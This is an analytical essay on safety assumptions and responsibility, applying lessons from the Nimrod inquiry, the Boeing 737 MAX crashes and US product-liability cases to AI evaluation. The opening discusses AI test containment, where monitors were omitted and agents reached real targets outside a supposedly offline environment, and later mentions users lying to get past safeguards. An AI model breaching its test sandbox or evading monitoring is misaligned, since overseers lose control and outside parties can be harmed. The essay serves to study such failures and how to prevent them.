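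Suppose, as an invented example, that a test has three barriers: a sealed network, a live monitor, and a model that stops when it realises that its target is real. If each fails independently in one test out of ten, all three fail in one test out of 1,000. Then suppose the tester leaves out the monitor because the model is well trained, and also tells the model that it is offline. If the network is open, that statement is false and makes the model more likely to mistake a real target for a simulated one. If the model then fails half the time, agents reach real targets in 0.1 × 0.5 of tests, or one in 20. That is 50 times the original risk, although the network is as reliable as before.

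A party can be excused for relying on someone else only if it had specific grounds for doing so and no easy way to check. Anthropic and OpenAI would struggle to meet that standard in the Irregular cases, because it is easy to try connecting to the internet from a test machine. Irregular would struggle too, since it built the environment, and no party is excused because another also failed to check.

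If everyone is asked to check, people may take less care because they expect others to catch their mistakes. One party should therefore have to confirm the boundary before each test, while the others remain free to verify it. The new rules partly do this. AISI will require a positive justification for internet access, and OpenAI is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Anthropic asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated. They are best placed to do this, but Anthropic still decides who receives a model without its filters, and it can ask to see the result of the check before providing one.

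## How have accident investigators treated false assumptions in aviation and other industries?

Most of what the public knows about the 2026 test incidents comes from the organisations that ran the tests. After an aircraft crash, by contrast, outside investigators can usually read the safety documents themselves. Two such inquiries, into a British reconnaissance aircraft and an American airliner, focused on assumptions in those documents.

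### "Safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded within minutes, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the aviation barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and reached a hot-air duct. The bay containing the duct had no fire suppression system, and *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that the crew could not reach it.

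The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, attributes the loss to design flaws from three periods. The manufacturers fitted the duct in about 1969, added a cooling pack in about 1979, and installed permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. Regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in 2002, and the Nimrod's safety case was the best chance to find these flaws. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team drew up the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

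The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. A long record is evidence of safety, but it is weaker than it seems. If a fleet had flown 300,000 hours (an invented figure) without a certain kind of fatal fire, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one fire per 100,000 hours. For a fleet that flies 10,000 hours a year, a fire every ten years would still be consistent with that record.

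The Nimrod's 30-year record was even weaker evidence of safety because much of it predated changes to the aircraft and how it was used. The aircraft had no permanent refuelling equipment for its first twenty years, and the RAF used it much more heavily from the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

The safety case listed hazard H73, which probably destroyed XV230, but BAE never assessed it properly. When BAE handed over its work in 2004, 40% of the hazards were still "Open" and 30% were "Unclassified", and H73 was both. Haddon-Cave found that BAE gave its customer and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. The ministry's team later rated H73 "Tolerable", although nobody had properly assessed it.

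In November 2004 a duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The engineers at the Nimrods' base might have connected the rupture with H73, but they had taken no part in the safety case, and Haddon-Cave says very few of them knew it existed.

| Party | Its task | Main findings against it | People criticised |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Identify and assess the hazards | Rushed the work and did not disclose how much was unfinished | 3 |
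| The ministry's Nimrod team | Manage the work and judge the remaining risks | Did not read BAE's reports carefully, and misjudged H73 | 3 |
| QinetiQ | Give independent advice | Signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports | 2 |
| Two successive Chiefs of Defence Logistics | Run the organisation that supported the aircraft | Presided over cuts and reorganisation that distracted staff from safety | 2 |

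Haddon-Cave could name people because his terms of reference, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, asked him to assess where responsibility lay. He assigned "substantial responsibility" to both BAE and the ministry's team and "a share" to QinetiQ, but gave no percentages. He also traced the failure to budget pressure, including a target to cut costs by 20% in five years. But he rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety", because he thought the problems lay in structure, culture and procedure, not indifference.

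BAE replied that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This is a fair point about the fire, since most of the wreckage disappeared, and it bears on whether a better safety case would have saved XV230. But it doesn't excuse leaving a catastrophic hazard unassessed, which would have been a failure even if the aircraft had landed safely.

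### What Boeing expected of its pilots

The Nimrod's safety case relied on a vague belief about the whole aircraft, whereas Boeing's assumption about the 737 MAX was specific, written down and partly tested.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. A high reading from a single sensor was enough to activate it. If the pilot corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

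Faulty readings activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In September 2019, the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* examined how Boeing had assessed the danger of MCAS activating by mistake. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, be able to correct it without exceptional skill or strength, act immediately to relieve the forces on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure if the movement continued.

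Because Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly, it classed the failure as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The class determines how reliable the equipment must be. The industry's usual targets allow a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. Boeing could therefore accept a failure rate up to 10,000 times higher than if it had classed the failure as catastrophic.

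Boeing tested its assumption about how pilots would respond by moving the stabiliser in a flight simulator as MCAS would. It did not simulate the faulty sensor behind the movement, which would also have made the control column shake and triggered warnings that speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The pilots in the simulator therefore faced one clear problem instead of the several confusing ones that the airline crews faced at once.

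A different crew had encountered the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They countered several nose-down movements before the captain switched off the electric stabiliser controls. When he switched them back on, the problem returned, so he switched them off for the rest of the flight. After landing he reported several alerts to an engineer, but the aircraft flew again with the same fault. The next crew countered more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in about six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few.

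The NTSB found that the crews on the three flights responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. One crew's survival shows that recovery was possible, but a safety assessment must be based on how often ordinary crews will recover, and one in three is far too few.

In Boeing's defence, its assumptions followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and it used them for all its models. One FAA document included the words "It is assumed that the pilot will take immediate action". However, another FAA document allowed manufacturers to assume that crews would respond correctly partly on the basis that the manufacturers had designed their warnings to minimise crew errors. Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with the combination of warnings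 that this fault produces, so it assumed correct responses without fully checking one of the grounds for doing so.

The NTSB addressed all seven of its recommendations to the FAA. Among other things, it asked the agency to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a fault, on other airliners as well as the MAX, and to develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A study the FAA ran with the industry had already concluded in 2002 that existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

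After the first crash, the immediate remedy still depended on pilots. In November 2018 the FAA ordered an expanded emergency procedure that told pilots to switch off the electric stabiliser controls and leave them off, while Boeing worked on a software update. Four months later the Ethiopian crew apparently switched the controls off, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. The flight data suggest that they later switched the controls back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. This departed from the procedure, but a more realistic assessment would have covered whether pilots in that position could follow it.

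### Who has answered for the MAX

*Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband died in the Ethiopian crash, heard Boeing admit 100% responsibility in civil court in August 2026, which leaves no share for the airline or its pilots in the case. A federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer who died in the same crash, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

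US prosecutors charged Boeing with criminal conspiracy to defraud the government. According to WTOP, they alleged that it had misled regulators about the flight-control system. Boeing pleaded not guilty in January 2023. In 2025 the Department of Justice agreed not to prosecute if the company paid about $1.1 billion and made reforms. *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (Wicho, 2025) reports that a judge dismissed the charge that November at the government's request, though he disagreed with dropping it.

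Victims' families challenged the agreement, but the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled on 31 March that the department had not violated their rights. In May, the court refused to rehear the case, saying it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). According to ch-aviation's *US court blocks families' challenge of Boeing MAX deal*, Boeing remains free from prosecution only while it complies with the agreement.

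The FAA has been held responsible mostly through criticism and pressure to change. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* devotes a chapter to the agency's oversight and its delegation of certification work, with sections on conflicts of interest and a history of bias in Boeing's favour. Some airlines have also brought claims. Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case* describes a lawsuit against Boeing by subsidiaries of Norwegian Air, which allege that it overstated the jets' safety. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash, published in October 2019, listed maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency as causes alongside Boeing's assumptions.

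Prosecutors charged Boeing over what it had told the regulator, not for making a bad assumption about pilots. Similarly, one of Haddon-Cave's most serious findings against BAE was that it had concealed how many hazards remained open. A reviewer who is shown a doubtful assumption has a chance to object and takes on some of the responsibility for missing it, but an author who hides the assumption keeps all of that responsibility. Victims still need compensation whether or not the assumption was disclosed to a regulator.

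### Rules that engineers drew from such failures

H73 passed through three organisations without anyone taking charge of it. One remedy was to make particular people answerable for the risk. In December 2009, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the 84 recommendations in his *Nimrod Review* (2009), including an independent airworthiness authority and an "entirely new Duty Holder structure". The new Military Aviation Authority opened in April 2010. Its manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, makes the operator, "who understands the system", responsible for identifying and managing risk.

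This duty extends to old assumptions. The ministry's working group on ageing aircraft, AAPWG, says in a paper that duty holders need a strategy for assessing hazards caused by the position of systems relative to one another, as with the Nimrod's fuel and hot duct. They can't simply rely on earlier analyses, because modifications or changes of use may have invalidated them. AI safety cases, by contrast, often don't name anyone who accepts the remaining risk.

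Haddon-Cave also wanted the armed forces and their regulator, not the manufacturer, to write safety cases, with a major role for front-line staff. He proposed calling them "Risk Cases", so that authors would look for risks instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) relays a similar criticism from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, in which authors look for evidence that supports their initial conclusion.

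The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says the Nimrod inquiry cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. That is a harsh reading of Haddon-Cave. He did say that the regime had produced "paper safety" and false confidence, but he also called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly and recommended keeping them. His complaint was that nobody had challenged the Nimrod safety case.

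A former railway inspector had already described the same problem at the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London, saying that audits tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom checked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The Ministry of Defence's safety case procedure now has separate entries for reviewing and approving assumptions and for removing caveats. But approval can't keep an assumption true, so somebody must also decide what evidence would count against it, watch for that evidence, and have the authority to act. A rule of this kind would have required the Nimrod team to reassess H73 when the duct ruptured in November 2004.

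Two standards for road vehicles develop these ideas. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, concerns vehicles that cause harm although no part has broken, because the sensors or software were not good enough for the situation. It applies to driver assistance as well as driverless cars. It asks the manufacturer to:

- specify what the system is for and where it should work;
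- identify conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, including foreseeable misuse, and change the design if the risk is unreasonable;
- test the dangerous situations it knows about and search for ones it doesn't;
- argue before release that the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitor vehicles on the road afterwards.

The standard defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the maker did not intend but that may result from readily predictable human behaviour. A driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to be driving well fits this definition, as does the Uber operator in Tempe. The standard excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which it calls "feature abuse", and leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards.

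The American standards organisation UL first published UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, in 2020. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It has long lists of topics that the safety case must address, including foreseeable misuse, so an author who leaves one out has to justify the omission. It does not set a pass mark or prescribe particular road tests.

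It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim no longer holds as written and the company has to investigate, even if nobody has been hurt. If Uber had used such indicators, it might have counted how often pedestrians crossed outside crosswalks, or how often operators looked down for more than two seconds. Either count could have exposed a false assumption before Herzberg's death.

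### How far the lessons carry over to AI

The NTSB could ask Boeing to consider all possible cockpit alerts because engineers can list them, and both road-vehicle standards start from a description of where the vehicle will drive. But nobody can list everything that people will ask of a general-purpose model, or every tool and document an agent will encounter. An AI developer can narrow the permitted uses and test those thoroughly, but otherwise it can test only a sample of uses. It then has to rely more on what it learns after release, which makes monitoring more important than in aviation.

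Pilots want to land safely, so air accident investigators mostly deal with honest people who are confused, badly trained or tired. Their methods suit cases where an AI user is in distress or trusts a chatbot too much, but are less suited to attackers. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate violations of the intended use, so a developer that copied its scope would cover the trusting user but leave out the person who lies to get past a safeguard. Such people are among the AI users most likely to cause severe harm, so the developer needs a threat model as well as a list of foreseeable mistakes.

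Accident records differ in quality as well as length. The NTSB could compare three flights with the same fault because each aircraft carried a recorder. A developer that hosts its own model may have far more data, but it has to know what to look for, as OpenAI's slow discovery of the Medicare breach showed. It may also never learn what a user did after the conversation ended. If the developer has released the model's weights, it may have no records.

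Haddon-Cave's advice to write safety cases in-house also needs care when applied to AI. He wanted to move the work from a manufacturer to the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. AI developers already write their own safety cases, so following his advice literally would change nothing. His reasoning would support giving a larger role to deployers and to the staff who handle misuse reports, and having an outside reviewer read the documents before signing anything.

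Thirty years of flying could not establish that the Nimrod was safe, so a few months without incident can establish very little about an AI model, particularly when the developer keeps adding tools and users. Repeating a safety test after each change is also of little use if the test keeps omitting the same conditions. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots reassessed the hazards in a simulator and Boeing kept the same hazard classification, but the simulator tests had still left out the alerts that a faulty sensor would cause.

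The most transferable finding is that people can handle each problem separately and still fail when the problems occur together. Models may do the same, and Anthropic's pre-release tests of Mythos 5 missed one such combination. Unlike a cockpit, a chatbot or agent has no complete list of these combinations, but a developer can start with the ones in its own incident reports.

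## When do courts hold a manufacturer to the way its product is really used?

Unlike accident investigators, who try to prevent future crashes, courts have to decide who pays for one that has already happened. A manufacturer facing a lawsuit often argues that somebody used its product in a way it wasn't made for. American courts have disagreed for decades about how much this defense should protect manufacturers. In the 1960s, they disagreed about whether crashes should count as part of a car's intended use.

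### Is a collision part of a car's purpose?

Roy Evans was driving a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon across an intersection when another car hit it from the left. The side of the wagon collapsed onto him and killed him. General Motors (GM) had built the car on an X-shaped frame with no steel rails along the sides. His widow, Barbara Evans, argued that such a collision was foreseeable and that side rails would have protected him better.

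The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ruled against the plaintiff without a trial. In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation*, Knoch (1966) wrote for the majority that GM only had to make the car reasonably fit for its intended purpose. That purpose "does not include its participation in collisions with other objects", even if GM could foresee them. Judge Knoch noted that GM also knew people might drive its cars into water, but nobody suggested that it had to fit them with pontoons. He considered any requirement that cars be safe in collisions a matter for legislators.

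The pontoon comparison ignores that cars crash far more often than they are driven into water. Judge Kiley, who dissented, noted that American traffic accidents were killing more than 45,000 people a year. He would have required manufacturers to provide reasonable protection against accidents that they can foresee and a careful buyer can't avoid. He also pointed to GM's advertising for its 1959 Oldsmobile, which promised that solid steel side rails gave "added protection against impacts on the body sides", so GM had evidently considered such impacts.

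Two years later the Eighth Circuit heard a case about another GM car, the 1963 Corvair. Erling Larsen was driving one when a head-on collision thrust the steering mechanism into his head. He alleged that the solid steering shaft began 2.7 inches in front of the front tyres, so it took the first force of the crash and carried it straight towards the driver. GM again argued that it had no duty to make a car safe to crash in.

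In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation*, Gibson (1968) called the view that a car's intended use excludes collisions "much too narrow and unrealistic". He kept the idea of intended use but extended it to collisions, because people can't travel by road without some risk of one. He cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time involved in an accident that injures or kills someone. A manufacturer that knows this can't claim that accidents fall outside the use it intends, so a car fit for its purpose has to offer reasonable protection in them.

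Gibson also set limits on a manufacturer's liability. A manufacturer must take reasonable care, given the technology of the time, but it does not have to build a car that is accident-proof or that floats. It pays only for the injuries that its design added. If a crash would have caused $100,000 of harm in a car with a reasonable steering column but caused $400,000 in the Corvair, GM would owe $300,000. GM objected that juries would find it hard to separate the two amounts, and Gibson replied that this difficulty was no reason to leave an injured person with nothing. The court decided only that Larsen could try to prove that the Corvair was defective.

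*Larsen*'s view prevailed. The federal trial court for the Southern District of Indiana was still quoting *Evans* in *Huff v. White Motor Corp* (1976), but on appeal the following year the Seventh Circuit abandoned the rule it had set in *Evans*. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, later included liability for added injuries in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law.

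A manufacturer therefore can't use the word "intended" to exclude something it knows will happen often. But the reasoning in *Larsen* depends heavily on statistics that GM and everyone else already had, so it is less useful for a misuse that has never happened before or that only a few people would attempt.

### Designs, warnings and misuse today

Each state's courts decide how much of a Restatement to follow, because it is not a statute. Under the 1998 version, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The injured person usually has to show what the manufacturer should have built instead.

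Whether the alternative is reasonable depends on what it would cost and what it would prevent. Gibson quoted a version of this test that weighs the likelihood and gravity of harm against the burden of precautions. In symbols, a precaution is worth taking when

B < (p₀ − p₁) × L

where B is its burden, L is the size of the loss, and p₀ and p₁ are the chances of that loss without and with the precaution. Suppose that locking a driver-assistance feature on unsuitable roads would cost $10 million across a fleet and prevent two deaths, which a court values at $12 million each. The precaution is worth $24 million and the manufacturer should take it. But if the feature also prevents accidents on those roads, and locking it would cost two other people their lives, the benefit disappears. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to argue about side effects as well as expense.

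Some states use other tests. Florida also lets a claimant show that a product was less safe than ordinary buyers expect when used as intended or in another way the manufacturer could foresee, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Either way, the manufacturer has to consider foreseeable use. Florida juries must also judge a design by the state of the art when the manufacturer made the product, rather than by later knowledge.

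A manufacturer should have considered foreseeable misuse when choosing a product's design. Unforeseeable misuse may defeat the claim altogether. In cases between these two, misuse can show that the user was the real cause of the harm, or reduce what the manufacturer pays. In *Spruill v. Boyle-Midway* (1962), a baby died after drinking furniture polish. The Fourth Circuit upheld a verdict against the manufacturers, even though the polish was not meant for drinking, because they could expect small children to be around a household product. Gibson cited the case for the rule that a manufacturer must take account of the environment in which people use its product.

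A warning can be enough when the danger is hidden and the manufacturer has no reasonable way to remove it. Obvious dangers need no warning, since, as Gibson wrote, "knives cut". Under the 1965 Restatement, a seller could assume that people would read and follow an adequate warning. Under the 1998 version, a manufacturer that can reasonably design a significant risk out of its product should do so instead of merely warning about it. An instruction that people predictably ignore is therefore a poor defence for a company that had an affordable way to enforce it.

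### A dropped phone in Key Largo

Tesla had such an instruction. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed but relies on the driver to watch the road. It had limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

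The owner's manual said that Autopilot's steering function was "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads" by a fully attentive driver. McGee was on a two-lane rural road that pedestrians often used. Tesla let drivers switch Autopilot on there anyway and relied on them to observe the limit. Software might have enforced it, since Uber's test cars in Arizona could drive themselves only on routes the company had mapped.

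Tesla also had records showing that McGee was breaking the rules. Autopilot locks out a driver who repeatedly fails to respond to its reminders, which the court papers call a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

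After settling with McGee, the victims' side sued Tesla. Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule before trial that McGee was the only legal cause of the crash. McGee had admitted knowing he was responsible for stopping at signs, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the collision. But he testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid it. Bloom ruled that an injury can have several legal causes and that the claimants had enough evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent. She sent the claims about design and warnings to a jury.

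Tesla's warnings were clear to anyone who found them, but *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that the warning claim survived partly because Autopilot's risks might be hard to find in a manual on the car's touchscreen. Tesla's publicity had also conflicted with its warnings. One video said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There was no evidence that McGee had seen it, though he thought he had probably watched a video of Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel.

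In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). In a motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped for a vehicle parked outside its lane while the driver was pressing the accelerator at that speed. It said that more than 70 models offered driver assistance and only one, a Cadillac, restricted the system to approved roads. Tesla considered the comparison with the Cadillac unfair because that car was designed for hands-free driving. It added that limiting Autopilot to certain roads would take a safety feature away from careful drivers.

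The point about braking strongly rebuts the claim that the car should have stopped itself, but it does little to rebut the claim about strikeouts, because Tesla could have locked McGee out for longer without better sensors. One of the claimants' experts suggested disabling the steering function for a week after three forced disengagements. Tesla already had the data to do that, and the lockout would mainly have affected drivers who kept ignoring the reminders.

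Causation is more doubtful. Drivers without Autopilot had run the same stop sign, and another of the claimants' experts conceded that she could not know whether McGee would have left his phone alone in an ordinary car. The claimants only had to show that Tesla's design was more likely than not a substantial factor, and it probably was, given how much McGee relied on Autopilot. But the evidence would not have justified putting most of the blame on Tesla. The company's best opportunity to prevent the crash was in the three months before it, and even the claimants accepted that McGee was better placed to avoid it in the last five seconds.

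### Dividing the damages

The rule of comparative fault divides responsibility for a harm among the parties by percentage. The jury put the victims' losses, before any division, at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for the claims over Benavides Leon's death.

| Claim | Full loss | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's death | $59.00m | $19.47m | $39.53m |
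| Angulo's injuries | $70.00m | $23.10m | $46.90m |
| Total | $129.00m | $42.57m | $86.43m |

Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share of the damages, so Tesla does not have to cover McGee's $86.43 million, and the victims receive from him only what he agreed to in the settlement. Some other states have joint and several liability, under which an injured person can sometimes collect the whole loss from any one party at fault. When a careless user can't pay, joint and several liability can shift his share to the manufacturer, but Florida's rule leaves that loss with the victim, who in this case was standing beside a parked car and had not agreed to anything.

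The result would have been different again if McGee himself had been injured and had sued Tesla. If his losses were $10 million, a state that simply applies the percentages of fault would award him $3.3 million. Marquette University Law School notes that most states would give him nothing, because they bar claims by people who are mostly to blame. It adds that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves. The same design and misuse can therefore cost a manufacturer tens of millions of dollars or nothing, depending on who gets hurt.

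The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish. *Benavides v. Tesla*, an article on the website CarComplaints, gives the total:

$19.47m + $23.10m + $200m = $242.57m

The punitive damages are about 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation. Tesla argued that Florida law caps them at three times that share, or $127.71 million, which would reduce the total to $170.28 million. A cap of three times the full compensation, or $387 million, would not reduce the award. Tesla also argued that it should pay no punitive damages and that the compensation was too high, since the jury awarded $20 million more than the claimants' lawyers had requested.

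The $200 million is a poor measure of what ignoring foreseeable misuse costs a company, because the jurors had also heard evidence that Tesla exaggerated what its cars could do, and suggestions that it had deleted data from the crash. Tesla protested that the judge had already rejected the accusation of bad faith over the data. But according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, she sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the claimants did not exist. As with Boeing and BAE, concealment may have hurt Tesla more than the original mistake.

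In another Florida case, by contrast, a state appeals court barred punitive damages over the 2019 death of a Model 3 driver because his widow had not shown that Tesla probably knew its self-driving feature would cause death or serious injury (Capriel, 2025, *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). Tesla says that decision should also have settled the question of punitive damages in the Key Largo case.

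Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026 and refused a new trial. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, as Insurance Journal (2026) had reported it was expected to do. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company on 9 July. So did several business groups, including NetChoice, which represents online companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

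*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed by business groups, argues that such verdicts act as an "innovation tax". A company that adds one safety feature may be sued for not adding three more, so it may decide to add none. This worry is reasonable for the braking claim, because automatic braking for objects outside the lane could have caused false alarms and other crashes. It is less persuasive for the strikeouts, because a longer lockout would have left Autopilot available to every driver who followed the manual.

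### When somebody commits a crime

McGee was careless but did not want to hurt anyone. Courts are more reluctant to hold a manufacturer responsible when the user is reckless, and even more reluctant when the user is a criminal. In *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (1967), the Seventh Circuit said that GM did not have to hide a car's reserve power in its advertising in case a "wantonly negligent driver" misused it. One of the judges agreed only because he felt bound by *Evans*, so the decision lost much of its support when *Evans* was overruled. Still, few people would want every manufacturer to be responsible for everything a reckless customer does.

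A deliberate crime by somebody else usually breaks the chain of causation, so courts treat the criminal, and no one further back, as the cause. The main exception is for crimes that the defendant should have been guarding against. Under the 1965 Restatement, roughly, a crime does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue Apartment Corp.* (1970), a landlord in Washington had reduced the security meant to protect tenants from intruders, despite a series of crimes in the building. An intruder then attacked a tenant in a hallway, and a federal appeals court held the landlord liable.

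Manufacturers of ordinary goods are seldom in that position. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the company that they said had made the ammonium nitrate in the bomb, alleging that it had sold an explosive grade as fertiliser. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), the Tenth Circuit ruled for the company. It reasoned that the company had no duty to anticipate the crime because building such a bomb was complicated and few people could do it.

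That reasoning relies on the crime being difficult to commit. It would not transfer easily to an AI model that could give novices the skill they lack, which is the danger that Clymer and colleagues' safety case addresses. A developer could still argue that few people want to carry out such an attack, but it would be harder to argue that few are able to if its own tests had shown that the model would help novices do it.

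### Firearms and the 2005 statute

Foreseeable misuse is not always enough to make a manufacturer liable. Gun manufacturers know that some people will use their products to commit crimes, but courts mostly refused to hold them liable even before Congress intervened. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns argued that manufacturers' careless marketing and distribution helped criminals get guns. New York's highest court held that the manufacturers owed the victims no duty of care, because the potential liability was vast and the connection between them ran through distributors, dealers and often a series of illegal sales. The court left room for a different result if claimants could show that a manufacturer was a direct link in the chain of events that led to the harm and was realistically able to prevent it.

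In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most civil suits against gun manufacturers and sellers over harm from the criminal or unlawful misuse of their products. One of its several exceptions allows a suit if the company knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns and the violation was a proximate, or legally sufficient, cause of the harm. Another allows claims for defective design when somebody uses the gun in a reasonably foreseeable way. But if a deliberate act that is also a crime caused the gun to fire, the statute treats that act as the only proximate cause of the harm.

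*Adames v. Sheahan* (2009) shows how much this changes. A 13-year-old boy in Illinois found his father's Beretta pistol, removed the magazine and thought the gun was unloaded. A round was still in the chamber, and he shot and killed his friend. The friend's parents argued that Beretta should have fitted a device that stops the pistol from firing without its magazine. Under *Larsen*'s approach they might have had a good case, because the mistake was easy to foresee and a safer design existed. But the Illinois Supreme Court held that the statute barred the design claim because the boy had deliberately pulled the trigger and had committed an offence by doing so, even though he had not meant to hurt anyone.

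Claimants have had more success with claims about marketing. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, families sued Remington, whose subsidiary had made the rifle, arguing that its advertising encouraged violent use and so broke Connecticut's law on unfair trade practices. The state's supreme court let that claim continue in *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019). Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022, before any jury had decided whether the advertising contributed to the killings.

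Mexico tried a similar route in 2021, when it sued American gun companies. It alleged that they supplied dealers they knew were selling to traffickers for Mexican cartels, failed to control their distribution networks, and designed and marketed some guns to appeal to cartel members. Mexico argued that this amounted to aiding and abetting illegal sales, which would have brought the suit within the exception for knowing violations.

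The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Justice Elena Kagan accepted that some dealers probably sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But aiding a crime requires taking part in it and wanting it to succeed, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that. It had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers helped with. The manufacturers' failure to police dealers more strictly was, at most, indifference. The court did not decide whether the chain from an American factory to a killing in Mexico was too long to count as proximate cause.

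The gun cases are a limited precedent for other industries. *Smith & Wesson* interprets a statute that covers only firearms, ammunition and their parts, so a fertiliser company or software developer can't invoke it. Mexico had to prove something close to complicity only because Congress had ruled out the easier claim of carelessness. *Hamilton* is more useful elsewhere because it applied ordinary negligence law. Its reasoning is also narrower, since a company that deals directly with the person who misuses its product, and can cut that person off, has something closer to the direct link that the New York court described.

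### Why malice matters

The decisions treat accidents, carelessness and malice differently, partly because precautions work better against some than others. A stronger steering column protects a driver whoever caused the crash. A phone lockout works on many careless drivers, since most of them are not trying to defeat a safety system. Criminals look for alternatives, so if one company makes its fertiliser harder to detonate, a determined bomber may buy a different brand or use a different explosive. In the formula above, p₁ then stays close to p₀, and even a cheap precaution may do too little to be worth requiring.

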